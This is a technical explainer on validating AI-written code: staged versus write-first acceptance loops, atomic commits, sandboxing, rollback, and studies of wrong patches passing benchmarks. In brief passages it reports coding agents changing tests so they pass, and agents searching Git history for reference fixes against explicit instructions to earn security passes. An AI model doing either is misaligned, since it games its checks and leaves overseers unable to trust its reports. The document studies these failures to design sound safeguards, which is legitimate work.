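DiSE combines proof with testing, which can bound the failure rate with far fewer tests than testing alone. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of real use. An automated solver proves in one query that all smaller inputs are safe, and DiSE then tests only the others. By the simple bound above, 300 clean runs on those inputs would limit the overall failure rate to about 1% of 0.57%, or one input in 17,500. Ordinary random testing would need more than 50,000 clean runs to show the same.

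### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes are random numbers, the time of day, network delays and the order in which parallel tasks finish. Engineers often rerun a flaky test after a failure and accept a pass.

Lu shows the danger with a calculation for a deliberately unreliable checker, which gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time, whether or not the program is correct. The table extends his calculation to correct programs and to a stricter rule. Its last column again assumes that 5% of candidates are correct.

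| Rule for acceptance | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Chance that an accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run passes | 75% | 25% | 14% |
| Any of three runs passes | 98% | 58% | 8% |
| At least two of three pass | 84% | 16% | 22% |
| All three pass | 42% | 2% | 59% |

Accepting a program that passes any one of three runs almost never rejects a correct program, but it more than doubles the false-acceptance rate. Requiring all three runs to pass lowers the false-acceptance rate but rejects more correct programs. A majority vote lowers both error rates compared with a single run. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If a test fails because the machine is short of memory during all three runs, three runs are not much better than one.

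The program itself may also be unreliable. Suppose a candidate has a timing fault that makes it crash in a quarter of its runs. If the validator reruns a failed test up to twice, it will accept the candidate 98% of the time and ignore any earlier failure, even though that failure was real evidence of the fault. Ray and Thakkar handle randomness by treating the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices, as one more input. Similarly, if the validator records the seed and other conditions of each run, an engineer can try to reproduce a flaky test's failure before deciding whether the test or the candidate caused it.

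### From the test machine to production

A program's behavior also depends on the environment it runs in, and a validator usually tests it in only one. On the test machine, prices might arrive as whole numbers, while the shop's live database sends them as text. The production server might have an older version of a package, less memory or hundreds of customers using it at once. A candidate that passes every test can fail immediately under these conditions.

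For safety-critical systems, IEC 61508 includes a table of how many failure-free hours justify a given confidence in a failure rate. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* notes that all those hours must have passed under identical circumstances, without even a change to another processor that runs the same instructions. By that standard, a pass on a developer's laptop is weak evidence about a server, and a pass from before a package update is evidence about a different system.

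Customers' orders can also change. The 300 random orders came from past sales, but a promotion next month could make large discounts much more common. If no kind of order becomes more than three times as common, the failure rate can at most triple, so a 1% bound becomes 3%. If the promotion introduces a kind of order the shop has never had, such as two discounts on one item, the old sample gives no bound for those orders.

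## Why writing first gives a weaker guarantee

Where the tests run matters for the project because people and programs keep using it before the tests finish and after a failure. But an accepted program is just as likely to be correct whether it was tested in a temporary directory or beside the shop's real payments file.

### The two loops

Here is a write-first loop for the shop's payments file, with a limit of three attempts:

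```
repeat up to 3 times:
    candidate = code from the model
    save candidate as payments.py in the live project
    if the validator passes it:
        return "accepted"
return "failed"
```

A staged loop needs a few more lines:

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    candidate = code from the model
    copy = new private copy of the live project
    save candidate as payments.py in copy
    if the validator passes copy:
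        commit payments.py to the live project
        return "accepted"
    delete copy
return "failed"
```

Suppose the model writes three versions of `amount_due` and all three fail.

| Step | Live `payments.py` in the write-first loop | Live `payments.py` in the staged loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Original | Original |
| System saves version 1 | Version 1, untested | Original |
| Version 1 fails | Version 1, rejected | Original |
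| System saves version 2 | Version 2, untested | Original |
| Version 2 fails | Version 2, rejected | Original |
| System saves version 3 | Version 3, untested | Original |
| Version 3 fails | Version 3, rejected | Original |
| Loop returns "failed" | Version 3, rejected | Original |

Both loops return the same answer, and neither reports a failed program as accepted, so both have acceptance safety. The staged loop changes the live project only after a pass, so the live file is always either the original or a version that passed. The write-first loop guarantees only that the file holds a version that passed if the loop returns "accepted". It guarantees nothing about the file while the loop is running or after it returns "failed". Iscan's algorithm for PYTHALAB-MERA is a write-first loop.

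The checkout page loads whatever is in `payments.py` and never receives the loop's return value, so writing a program to that file has the same effect on the page as accepting it. In a write-first loop, acceptance safety protects only code that waits for the loop's return value before using the program.

The exposure also lasts longer than the tests. Suppose the model takes one minute to write each version, the tests take two minutes, and the third version passes. The first version enters the file after one minute and the third passes after nine, so the file holds unapproved code for eight minutes. For two of those minutes, the version in the file has already failed and the model is still writing the next one. Restoring the original after each failure would cut the exposure to six minutes, but the file would still hold unapproved code while the tests ran.

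Both designs are in use. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, some agent sessions in the code editor write pending edits to disk straight away, and the developer later keeps or undoes them. This lets the developer try the change in the real project. In *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating agents, each session must declare one of two modes. Agents either change the shared state and then announce it, or wait for a coordinator to authorise each change. If they change the state first, conflicts found later may need further operations to compensate for them. The protocol forbids mixing the modes within a session, because a system that switches between them silently is hard to audit.

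### Between the write and the verdict

If the machine loses power while the tests on version 1 are running, `payments.py` still holds version 1 after the restart. The tests have produced no result, and the loop that would have rejected the file is no longer running. In a staged loop, the same crash leaves an abandoned copy, which the system can delete.

Other programs may also read the file in the meantime. Many development servers have a *file watcher*, which reloads the program whenever a file changes, so version 1 can start handling orders within seconds. A second agent may read version 1, see that it returns the discount, and write an invoice page that subtracts `amount_due` from the price. For a 2,000-cent order at 10% off, that gives the right total of 1,800 cents. After a correct version replaces version 1, the invoice page is still in the project and bills the customer only 200 cents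 for the same order.

Some configuration files take effect as soon as a program saves them, for example by changing which commands an editor runs. Testing after the save is too late to prevent that. GitHub (2025) added a confirmation step to Copilot's agent mode in VS Code before the agent writes to certain sensitive files. But VS Code's security guide warns that approving edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

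A write-first loop can also destroy the last good version. If the developer had spent an hour editing `payments.py` without committing to Git, saving version 1 over it would erase those edits, and Git could restore only the last committed version.

Finally, files and data left by a failed attempt can affect the next test. Suppose version 1 creates a file called `rates.json` and then fails for an unrelated reason. Version 2 reads `rates.json` but never creates it. It passes because the file is still there, then crashes on the production server, where the file doesn't exist. Leftover data can also cause correct code to be rejected. If version 1 added order 1001 to the test database, a correct version 2 may fail because that order number is already taken. A staged loop avoids both problems only if it makes a new copy for each attempt and resets anything else the tests use, such as the database.

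Acceptance safety also fails if a candidate can change the tests or the verdict. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports that include cases of agents changing tests to make them pass.

### What a staged loop needs

The private copy has to cover everything a candidate might change. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that agents also install packages, create build files and edit hidden settings, and that common methods such as Git stashes and temporary directories don't capture all these changes. Their file system, BranchFS, gives each attempt its own view of the whole workspace and copies a file only when the attempt first modifies it (*copy-on-write*). Creating a view took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace had 100 files or 10,000. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, report that ordinary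 directory copying takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. Even ten seconds is short compared with a test suite that takes several minutes, so speed is rarely a good reason to write first.

BranchFS still has gaps. A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another path. If it points to an absolute path outside the branch, a candidate that writes through it changes the original file instead of a private copy.

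The validator should also run its own copy of the tests, from a place where the candidate can't write, and record the verdict there.

The system must then commit exactly what it tested. An agent might make one last edit after the tests, or an automatic formatter might rewrite the file. To catch such changes, the system can calculate a *hash* of the candidate before testing and refuse to commit anything with a different hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. *PatchBoard* (2026), which manages state that several agents share, applies each patch to a temporary copy, validates the result, and records the accepted patch with a hash of the resulting state. *Loop Engineering* (2026) ties approval to both the exact version and the environment.

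### When the project changes during the tests

A hash of the candidate doesn't show whether the rest of the project is still the same. Suppose the new `amount_due` calls a helper in `prices.py`, and a second agent renames that helper while the tests are running. The candidate passes in its private copy, where the helper still has its old name. Once the system commits the candidate, the checkout page crashes. Engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, because something changes between the check and the moment the system relies on the result.

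*StagedWorkspace* (2026) guards against part of this by storing the hash of the file each edit started from. If the accepted version of that file has since changed, the system treats the edit as stale and leaves it for an agent or reviewer to resolve. This would stop two agents from overwriting each other's work on `payments.py`, but it would miss the renamed helper because `payments.py` itself hasn't changed.

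A version number for the whole project would catch it. *AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a number for the state of a long-running task. If the state has changed since a step began, the system must either reject the result or rebuild the proposed change on the current version and rerun every check. The commit also specifies the version the system checked and succeeds only if that version is still current. Otherwise, the result does not count as accepted, even though it passed its checks.

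With these safeguards, the central part of the staged loop becomes:

```
base = current version of the live project
copy = private copy of base, plus the candidate
tested = saved snapshot of copy, identified by its hash
run the validator on copy
if it passes:
    switch the live project from base to tested,
    but only if it is still at base
```

The system commits the saved snapshot, not the folder as it stands after the tests, because the candidate may have changed files there while running. Git's `git update-ref` command can do the last step. Given a new value and an expected old value, it changes a reference, such as a branch, only if the current value matches the old one. If the system checked the version and then switched in two separate steps, another agent could commit between them.

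In a busy project, this rule can keep good code out for a long time. Suppose the tests take ten minutes and other people commit at random, once every five minutes on average. The chance that nobody commits during a test run is e<sup>−2</sup>, or 13.5%, so the candidate would need more than seven runs on average. A queue that tests and commits one change at a time avoids the repeated work but makes everyone wait. Wang and Zheng instead make the original workspace read-only while any private branches of it exist. When one branch commits, the system invalidates the others because they started from a state that is now out of date. This suits several attempts at the same task, but a developer who wanted to fix a typo in the meantime would have to wait.

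The verdict can also be out of date. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a patch that passes its required tests and then fails a later check. The agent responsible for merging may merge only if it has seen the required passes and no later failure. It merges the patch because the failure message hasn't reached it yet. An acceptance gate avoids this if it has a fixed list of checks and waits for every result, but it can't take into account a check that starts after the commit.

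### Replacing one file

A commit should be *atomic*, meaning that others see only the old state or the new one. Saving over `payments.py` does not guarantee this, because many programs empty the file before writing the new text. The checkout page might load an empty file or half a function, even if the new code passed every test.

The usual solution takes four steps:

```
write the accepted program to payments.py.tmp
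flush payments.py.tmp to disk
rename payments.py.tmp to payments.py
flush the directory to disk
```

The rename protects programs that are reading the file. The POSIX standard for Unix-like operating systems requires the name `payments.py` to stay visible throughout the rename and refer to either the old file or the new one (The Open Group, 2024). A program that already has the old file open can finish reading it. If the rename fails for any reason other than a physical input or output error, the existing file stays as it was.

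The temporary file should be on the same file system as the real one, because a rename between two file systems can fail. This is easy to get wrong in a staged loop, since many machines keep their temporary directory on a separate file system. In that case, the standard `mv` command copies the file instead, so a program could again read an incomplete file.

The two flushes protect against a crash. Operating systems keep recent writes in memory and send them to the disk later, not always in the original order. A *flush*, which programs request by calling `fsync`, makes the program wait until its data has reached the storage device. Without the first flush, the rename might reach the disk before the new code does, and after a power cut `payments.py` could be empty or contain garbage. Without the second, the rename might be lost, and the old version would come back after the system had reported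 the new one as accepted. That is less harmful because the old version worked, but the acceptance record would no longer match the file.

Hellwig, in *Failure-Atomic file updates for Linux*, calls writing a new file, flushing it and renaming it the only portable way to update a file atomically. This method still depends on details that the POSIX standard leaves open. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, in *Crash Consistency*, call it a myth that POSIX defines what happens in a crash, and note that flushed data may still be in a disk's own cache when the power fails. *SquirrelFS* (2024) describes an older file-system design in which a crash during a rename can leave both names in place.

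Experienced programmers often make mistakes here. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated crashes in 11 widely used systems, including Git and several databases, and found 60 weaknesses (*All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*). About half could cause trouble on Linux file systems then in use. In Git, a rename could reach the disk before the data it depended on, after which the repository accepted no further commits. In 2025, Gu, Neal and colleagues found 18 such bugs in eight production systems (*Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing*). Pillai and colleagues advise developers to use a library such as SQLite where possible instead of writing these steps themselves.

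### Replacing several files together

Suppose the accepted change affects both `payments.py` and `invoice.py`. A rename replaces each file atomically, but between the two renames the shop has new payment code and an old invoice page. A crash at that point could make the mismatch permanent. Renaming a new project folder over the old one doesn't work either, because POSIX requires the rename to fail if the old folder contains anything.

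The solution is to leave the old files alone, write a complete new version elsewhere, and then change one small pointer to refer to the new version. The database RocksDB works this way. Gu and colleagues describe how it keeps information about its data files in a file called `MANIFEST`, and the name of the latest `MANIFEST` in a file called `CURRENT`. To switch versions, RocksDB writes a temporary file and renames it to `CURRENT`. In one rare case, RocksDB skipped the final flush of the directory, so a crash could undo the switch.

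The shop could keep each version in its own folder, such as `release-41` and `release-42`, and point a symbolic link named `current` to the live one. Renaming a new link over the old one switches all the files at once. But a program could still open `payments.py` before the switch and `invoice.py` after it. To avoid that, it has to look up the link once and load everything from that folder.

A Git branch is also a pointer to one commit, which records the whole project. Git updates each reference, such as a branch, atomically, but according to its manual, someone reading several references while they are updated together may see only some of the changes. Moving a branch also doesn't update the files in a developer's folder. Git replaces those one at a time when the developer checks out the new version, so if the shop's checkout page runs directly from that folder, it may run on a mix of old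 and new files even though the branch changed atomically.

### What staging cannot contain

Validation runs the candidate, which can affect more than the files in its private copy. If a test places an order and the candidate emails the customer, deleting the copy won't unsend the email. If the candidate opens the real `payments.py` by its full path and changes it, a staged loop loses write-time safety too. VS Code's security guide similarly warns that Git worktrees, which are extra working folders for the same repository, separate the files but don't restrict access to the machine or to external services.

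A staged loop therefore also needs a sandbox where the live project is absent or read-only. Blocking the network prevents most outside effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) disables outbound access while it tries an agent's commands, because restoring a container can't undo effects outside it. But some tests need the network, and VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* notes that a sandbox that allows network access doesn't guarantee that data stays on the machine.

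*Cordon* (2026) proposes delaying outside effects until the commit. An email would wait in a queue, and the system would send it if the change passed and discard it otherwise. *Cordon*'s rule allows a commit only if the change is valid, the outside effects are still waiting, and the system can recover the local state. Once an effect has left the system, the most anyone can do is record it or compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. Wang and Zheng leave this kind of buffering to future work.

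Holding effects back works for emails but not for requests that need a reply. If `payments.py` sends a bank a request to approve a card, the test can't continue until it gets a reply. Developers usually replace the bank with a stand-in that returns prepared replies. This makes the test safer, but passing it is weaker evidence that the code works, because the real bank may reply differently.

### Which files are live

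Many coding agents edit files in place and then run the tests. If the agent works in a disposable container, and the system copies its changes to the main project only after they pass, no untested code reaches the main project. This loop is write-first for the container's files but staged for the main project. A separate Git branch can provide the same protection, as long as the agent has its own working folder and nobody relies on that branch.

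Anyone who claims write-time safety therefore has to specify which files count as live. Whether a file is live depends on who uses it before the verdict. If the shop's server automatically publishes a preview of every branch and sends the link to customers, an agent's branch is live even though the main branch hasn't changed. A file that nobody relies on, like the one in PYTHALAB-MERA's experiments, isn't live.

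The same folder can be live for one system and private for another. Wang and Zheng allow branches within branches, each committing to the one above it. An agent might try two fixes for the same bug in separate sub-branches, commit the better one to its own branch, and run longer tests before changing the project. A short test may be enough for the first commit, since only that agent depends on the result.

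### When rollback is as good as staging

A write-first loop could save the original before each attempt and restore it after a failure. The live project would then end in the same state as in a staged loop if the restore always runs, covers everything that changed, and doesn't erase anyone else's work. Even then, the two loops are equivalent only if nobody used the files between the write and the restore.

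It is hard to guarantee that the restore always runs, because a crash can stop the program responsible for it. Databases deal with this by writing the old data to a log before changing anything and checking the log whenever they restart. In *Crash Consistency*, Pillai and colleagues show a simple version of this method that looks correct but fails on every widely used file-system configuration. On some, the log can be deleted from the disk before the last data changes reach it, so a crash can leave the database half-changed with nothing to restore it from. Reliable rollback therefore requires flushing writes to disk as carefully as an atomic commit does.

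A rollback can also restore too little. Claude Code's rewind feature undoes the agent's direct file edits but not changes made by shell commands. If the agent edits `payments.py` and then runs a command that deletes `invoice.py`, rewinding restores `payments.py` but not `invoice.py`. *AuditCoder* (2026) counts a rollback as successful only if both the code and the results of the development checks match their earlier values. This test gives better evidence than a message that the restore command finished, but it can't detect a change that no check covers.

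Restoring every file may not restore the programs that are running. Dong and colleagues note that a process can keep a file's contents in memory after a rollback has removed them from the disk. The shop's server, for example, could go on charging customers with version 1 until somebody restarted it. Their system restores files and processes together. An agent can have a similar problem. Undoing edits in VS Code does not rewind the agent's conversation, so the model may continue as if its change were still there.

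A restore can also remove too much. If the developer fixes a typo in `payments.py` while the tests are running, putting back the saved original erases the fix. The system can detect the fix by comparing hashes before restoring the file, but then somebody has to combine the two versions by hand.

The system could lock `payments.py` during each attempt so that nobody uses an untested version. With three attempts and two minutes of tests each time, the shop would have no working checkout for six minutes. A staged loop can leave the original in service the whole time.

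## Experiments on how often wrong programs pass

Staging keeps code that fails its tests out of a project, but it doesn't catch wrong code that passes them. To measure how common such code is, researchers take programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, run them on stronger tests, and count how many fail.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 60 pass the ordinary tests, and 12 of those 60 fail the stronger ones. Then at least 20% of the accepted programs are wrong. The false-acceptance rate from the earlier formula is instead the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests. If all 40 rejected programs were also wrong, that rate would be 12 out of 52, or 23%.

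In all these experiments, every program counted as accepted had passed its tests. The results therefore show how far to trust accepted code, but they don't measure whether a system has acceptance safety or write-time safety.

### Small functions with many more tests

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval, the 164 small Python problems from the Codex experiments, and MBPP, another set of basic Python tasks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions with extra tests for each problem. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models included Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, all now well behind the best models.

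One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen, an early model, picked out the right numbers but cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. For some models, code that had passed the original tests was correct less often than a single untested program from GPT-4o, so no number of retries would let them match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

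The earlier limit of five attempts applied when accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good. Stroebl and colleagues also tried other ratios of harm to benefit, up to eight. The best limit was often below ten attempts, and when the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B help explain why. They classed 58% of the HumanEval+ tasks as easy for this model and the rest as hard. It solved the easy tasks 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The original tests passed a quarter of its wrong programs. These numbers imply that a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. Later attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, so a program accepted on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and on the third 42%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good,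 the system should stop after two attempts.

The extended tests also had faults. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers. The researchers dropped these tasks, but looking for tasks where every such program fails would not catch a test that unfairly rejected only some of the correct programs.

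In October 2026, Iyengar revisited the question with published samples from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and reran 80,403 of the CodeContests programs. He found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass. This is compatible with the earlier result because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. For example, if a weak model writes 1,000 programs, gets 20% right, and 10% of its wrong ones pass, the tests accept 200 correct programs and 80 wrong ones. If a strong model writes 1,000, gets 80% right, and 30% of its wrong ones pass, they accept 800 correct programs and 60 wrong ones. Only 7% of the strong model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with 29% of the weak model's.

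### Patches compared with the developers' own fixes

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from Python projects, which human reviewers selected from a larger set. To decide whether a patch solves an issue, the benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, retested the 877 passing patches from three coding tools in two ways.

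They first ran all the tests in each project and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' fix passed. They reran those tests 20 times on the developers' fix to remove flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces.

They also built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both versions of the code and asks for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if it passes every time on one and fails at least once on the other.

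| Tool | Passing patches | Failed the project's full tests | Behaved differently from the developers' fix | Score before and after the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) | 62.2%, 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) | 60.2%, 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) | 53.0%, 49.2% |

The failures in the third column are easy to prevent because the tests already existed and a gate only has to run them. In one case, a patch changed how the web framework Django encoded session data in an older format, so the encoding no longer matched the existing decoder.

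The fourth column is harder to interpret, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the correct behavior.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy reported imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were imaginary. An undecided case involved Matplotlib, a plotting library, which crashed when a program tried to save a figure object. After the patch, a saved figure loaded without its drawing canvas. With the developers' fix, the canvas was still available, but the issue did not specify that it should be.

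If the 77 patches are typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and the tools' scores were about six points too high. The 11% includes only patches that the researchers were sure were wrong. If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that passed both retests.

### Tests aimed at plausible mistakes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested a much larger set of patches on the same benchmark. The set contained 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents that scored highest on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages.

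The first stage fills gaps in test coverage. A program traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so in the second stage the model writes wrong patches that still pass, then adds tests to catch them. For `amount_due`, such a patch might handle every discount correctly except one of exactly 100%. The first-stage tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 198 of the 500 tasks, and adding the second stage raised this to 251.

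A test written with the developers' fix in view can easily require details found only in that fix. To prevent this, the model reviewed its own tests for details such as exact error messages. It also loosened any test that rejected a patch judged equivalent to the fix by a vote of three models. The researchers then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 with tests still tied to the developers' version. They corrected these tests and also calculated the results without the 53 tasks. The table also shows results on the same patches for UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests.

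| Added tests | Patches rejected, out of 11,041 | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 (1.0%) | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.22 points |
| SWE-ABS with the 53 tasks corrected | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.56 points |

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. It lost 21% of its passes, slightly more than the average, so a higher score at the top of this leaderboard did not mean more reliable passes. Scores also fell by 16.46 points on average on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks evidently don't have better tests.

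It is still unclear how many of the 2,184 rejections were unfair. Yu and colleagues give a false-rejection rate of 10.6% (53 of 500), but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, but they had no category for correct patches.

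One of the paper's examples is debatable. A Django issue contained a request to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The developers' fix converted the password to text first, and 25 patches that left this out passed the original tests. Those patches would crash if somebody had entered the password as a number. That is a real weakness, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and some reviewers would have accepted the patches.

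### When a model writes the tests

SWE-bench's original tests come from the projects' developers. A coding system working on a new request often has no such tests and has to generate its own. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 repository tasks, models wrote both the patches and the tests used to accept them. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own tests, which the system had not seen, on the accepted patches.

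| Model that wrote the patches | Accepted at first | Of these, failed the unseen tests | Accepted after revision | Of these, failed the unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revising the code after failed tests added 22 accepted patches for each model. The number of wrong patches accepted also rose, by 14 for one model and 13 for the other, so wrong patches made up more than half of the increase. Both models are old, and newer ones may write better tests. But they can still make the same mistake in the test as in the code, as they can with formal specifications.

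*SWEPatchTest* (2026) benchmarks the tests that systems write. Each of its 619 tasks has a pool of correct patches and a pool of wrong ones, and a good set of tests must accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. Wu and colleagues report that the best system managed this on only 9.21% of tasks. On 59.29%, its tests met the usual standard for reproducing a bug, which is to fail on the original faulty program and pass on the developers' fix. The 9.21% score is low partly because one wrong verdict on any patch fails the whole task. The labels for correct and wrong patches come from existing benchmark tests, so they include those tests' mistakes.

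### When the stronger test is the mistake

Adding tests can't reduce the number of programs in a fixed set that fail, even if the added tests are wrong. A higher failure count therefore doesn't by itself show that a retest is better.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has coding agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its own test suite. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Three models once produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference answer because the reference used a scale factor missing from the specification.

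Running programs known to be correct through the new tests can reveal such defects. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes this check on 50 problems. The added tests rejected wrong programs as intended on some problems, but on others they rejected many correct programs without catching any more wrong ones.

A sound test can still lead to a wrong verdict if the system misreads its result. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which correcting the program that reads test logs was enough to change the verdict on 79 patches.

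### Code that works but isn't secure

A program can do everything its user asked and still let an attacker in, so *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tests for function and security. The benchmark has 98 cases based on real vulnerabilities at the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 22 types of weakness in five programming languages. A program must pass the functional tests before the security tests start, and the model gets up to three chances to repair it. For weaknesses that are hard to test by running the code, such as poor encryption, a panel of language models votes instead.

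In one case, a function runs `ping` on a server and returns the average delay. The faulty version works on ordinary addresses, but it puts the address between quotation marks inside a shell command. An attacker can supply an address containing a quotation mark, which ends the quoted part and lets them add their own command. The security tests try several hostile addresses and check whether the added command created a file.

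The functional tests for this case would pass a function that ran `ping` and always returned zero, even though two security experts reviewed every test. The tests could also reject a correct function, because one requires an average delay of no more than 10 milliseconds to a particular Alibaba server, and the true delay would be higher on a machine far from that server.

The technical report doesn't include scores for individual models, but they are available for another benchmark with the same two-part design. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, in which agents add features to existing projects. A human developer had written each feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw, so the researchers could base the security tests on that fix. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* describes a public leaderboard based on the 200 SusVibes tasks. Endor Labs sells security software,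 so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

On that leaderboard, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor had the highest security score, 24%, and a functional score of 84.9%. So it wrote code that worked but wasn't secure on at least 60.9% of the tasks. If a gate had run only functional tests, at least 71% of the code it accepted would have failed the security tests. This share would be much lower in everyday work, because SusVibes consists entirely of features that a developer once got wrong.

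Functional scores are a poor guide to security here. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor scored 84.4% on function and 7.8% on security, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scored 62.6% and 17.3%. Endor Labs also found agents searching a project's Git history for the original fix, against explicit instructions, and had to add a check to keep some of them from earning security passes for code they had looked up.

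### From benchmarks to a company's own tests

None of these percentages applies directly to the shop, because its tests might be better or worse than a benchmark's, and its requests easier or harder. SWE-ABS also stops at the end of 2025, so its figures don't cover the much stronger models released in 2026.

In one respect, SWE-bench makes the gate look more effective than it would be in ordinary use, because its tests include some that developers wrote for the exact issue and that the agent never sees. When the shop asks for a new kind of discount, its existing tests probably don't cover it, and the agent can usually read those tests and adjust its code until they pass. On the other hand, the shop would normally run all its tests, and doing the same on SWE-bench would have caught the 68 patches that failed in Wang and colleagues' first retest.

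Retesting accepted code also can't measure how often the ordinary tests reject correct programs, because it leaves out the rejected programs. A study would have to check a sample of those too.

The shop could apply the same method to its own code by picking 50 accepted changes at random, writing stronger tests for each, and checking by hand whether each new failure comes from a mistake in the code or in the test. If 5 of the 50 changes were wrong, the best estimate of the share of all accepted changes that are wrong would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%.

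## Human review of code that passed

Stronger tests can show that an accepted program gives a wrong answer. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, also consider whether the code fits the rest of the project and whether later developers will be able to work on it. So a change can pass every test and still not be fit to *merge* into the project's main version.

A version of `amount_due` might charge every customer correctly but repeat forty lines of rounding code that the project already keeps in a helper. A maintainer would probably send it back, because anyone who later changed the rounding would have to do it in two places. The validator was still right to pass it. If the maintainer instead found that the function crashes on a free item, the validator's pass would be a false acceptance.

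### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to resolve issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, so the other 31 had failed.

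The maintainers worked in private copies of the projects and accepted each change or asked for revisions. Like the retesting experiments, the study measures how reliable a pass is, not whether a system has acceptance safety or write-time safety.

METR didn't tell the maintainers where each change came from, and included 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these 47, but rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement with the earlier decisions to merge was therefore over finishing touches.

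METR used the 68% as a baseline, dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68 so that 100% means doing as well as the human changes. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. They therefore rejected about six in ten of the changes that had passed, or four in ten after allowing for how often they rejected human work. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share rejected at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches METR's unadjusted results.

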